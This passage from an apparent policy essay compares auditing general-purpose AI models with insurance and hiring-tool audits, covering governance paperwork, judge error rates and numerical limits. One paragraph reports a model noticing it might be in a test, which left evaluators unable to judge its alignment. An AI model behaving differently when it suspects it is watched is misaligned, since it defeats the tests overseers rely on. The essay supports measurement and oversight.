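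The behaviour of a general-purpose model also depends on its setting. A filter may block dangerous answers, while access to email or a payment account may let the model do harm that it could not do in a chat window. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix an unfair output. In a study that Huang and Hooker cite, people's judgements of emotion stayed close to an algorithm's biased scores even after the researchers warned them about its limits.

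A developer can't test every product that its customers build. It seems reasonable to make the developer test the model in common settings and the customer test the finished product. The model still needs its own audit, since someone may remove the filter.

### Don't accept paperwork as a test result

Colorado's governance rule and the NAIC's bulletin both call for written programmes but set no discrimination test. The White House's deadlines have the same weakness, because a company could form its team, hire its auditor, announce its plan, write its standards and hold its board meeting before anyone measured how the model behaves.

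A test is sometimes worthless without written records. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of a tool's first use in 86 percent of the hiring audits. They also struggled to compare results from different years, because without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed. They want employers to publish who reviewed the results and who is responsible for acting on them. Governance can also cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. But a company can keep excellent records on a model that behaves badly, so a law should require the measured results separately.

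### Where insurance is a poor guide

Insurance is one of the easier industries in which to require audits, because insurers need a licence and state regulators can demand their records. The US has no equivalent licence for releasing a general-purpose AI model. Insurers also record their losses in dollars, so an analyst can eventually compare a price with the claims it was meant to cover. Nobody keeps comparable accounts of the harm done by AI models, and there is no agreed way to add up harms as different as a leaked password and bad medical advice.

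An insurance algorithm also has a narrow range of outputs, usually a yes or no, or a price, and it gives the same applicant the same answer each time. A general-purpose model can receive almost any request and may answer the same one differently each time. An auditor of such a model has to sample both requests and answers, and then a person or, often, another AI model must judge which answers are harmful.

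Errors by this judge can distort the result, much as wrong race labels do in insurance. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time. The judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

That is almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. A judge that flagged no harmless answers but missed half the harmful ones would give a measured rate of 0.5 percent.

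Models also change quickly, so an annual audit, like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, could describe a version the company has already replaced.

The most unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. An ordinary pricing formula would do this only if a company programmed it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, but a language model can pick up clues by itself that a scenario is artificial. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's safety tests, describes a check by the outside testing group Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This is close to a verdict of insufficient information, and more runs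 of the same test would not have helped.

In other ways, AI models are easier to audit than insurance algorithms. An auditor can run an AI model thousands of times in a day, while a life insurer may wait decades for its customers' claims. The auditor also doesn't need to know anyone's race to test for many dangers, such as a model breaking into computer systems.

### Is it too early for numerical limits?

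Colorado's draft is good evidence for caution in requiring audits. If the state had adopted it, insurers might have dropped harmless variables and kept real proxies. Companies would also have had reason to aim just under the limit, at 4.9 percent, and to oppose any change that made their existing tests obsolete.

When New York City passed its law, the bias audit was, in Mayuga's words, a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept." Gerchick and colleagues want stronger audit laws but acknowledge that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out, partly because policymakers might first have to agree on open problems in the field. Frontier models are less well understood than hiring tools, so a number chosen today could be badly wrong.

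On the other hand, Colorado has waited more than three years since publishing its draft, and its insurers still report on governance without describing any tests. The evidence needed for a better limit will exist only if someone runs the tests, and companies have little reason to publish embarrassing results unless the law requires it.

Waiting therefore seems much easier to justify for penalties than for measurement. Colorado could have required insurers to run its draft test for a year and report the results without penalties. The Division would probably have learned within months that nearly every variable failed. An AI regulator could begin the same way with a fairly narrow harm, such as unauthorised access to computer systems. Each developer would run the same test on the same kinds of task, and the regulator would publish the failure rates before deciding how low they had to be.
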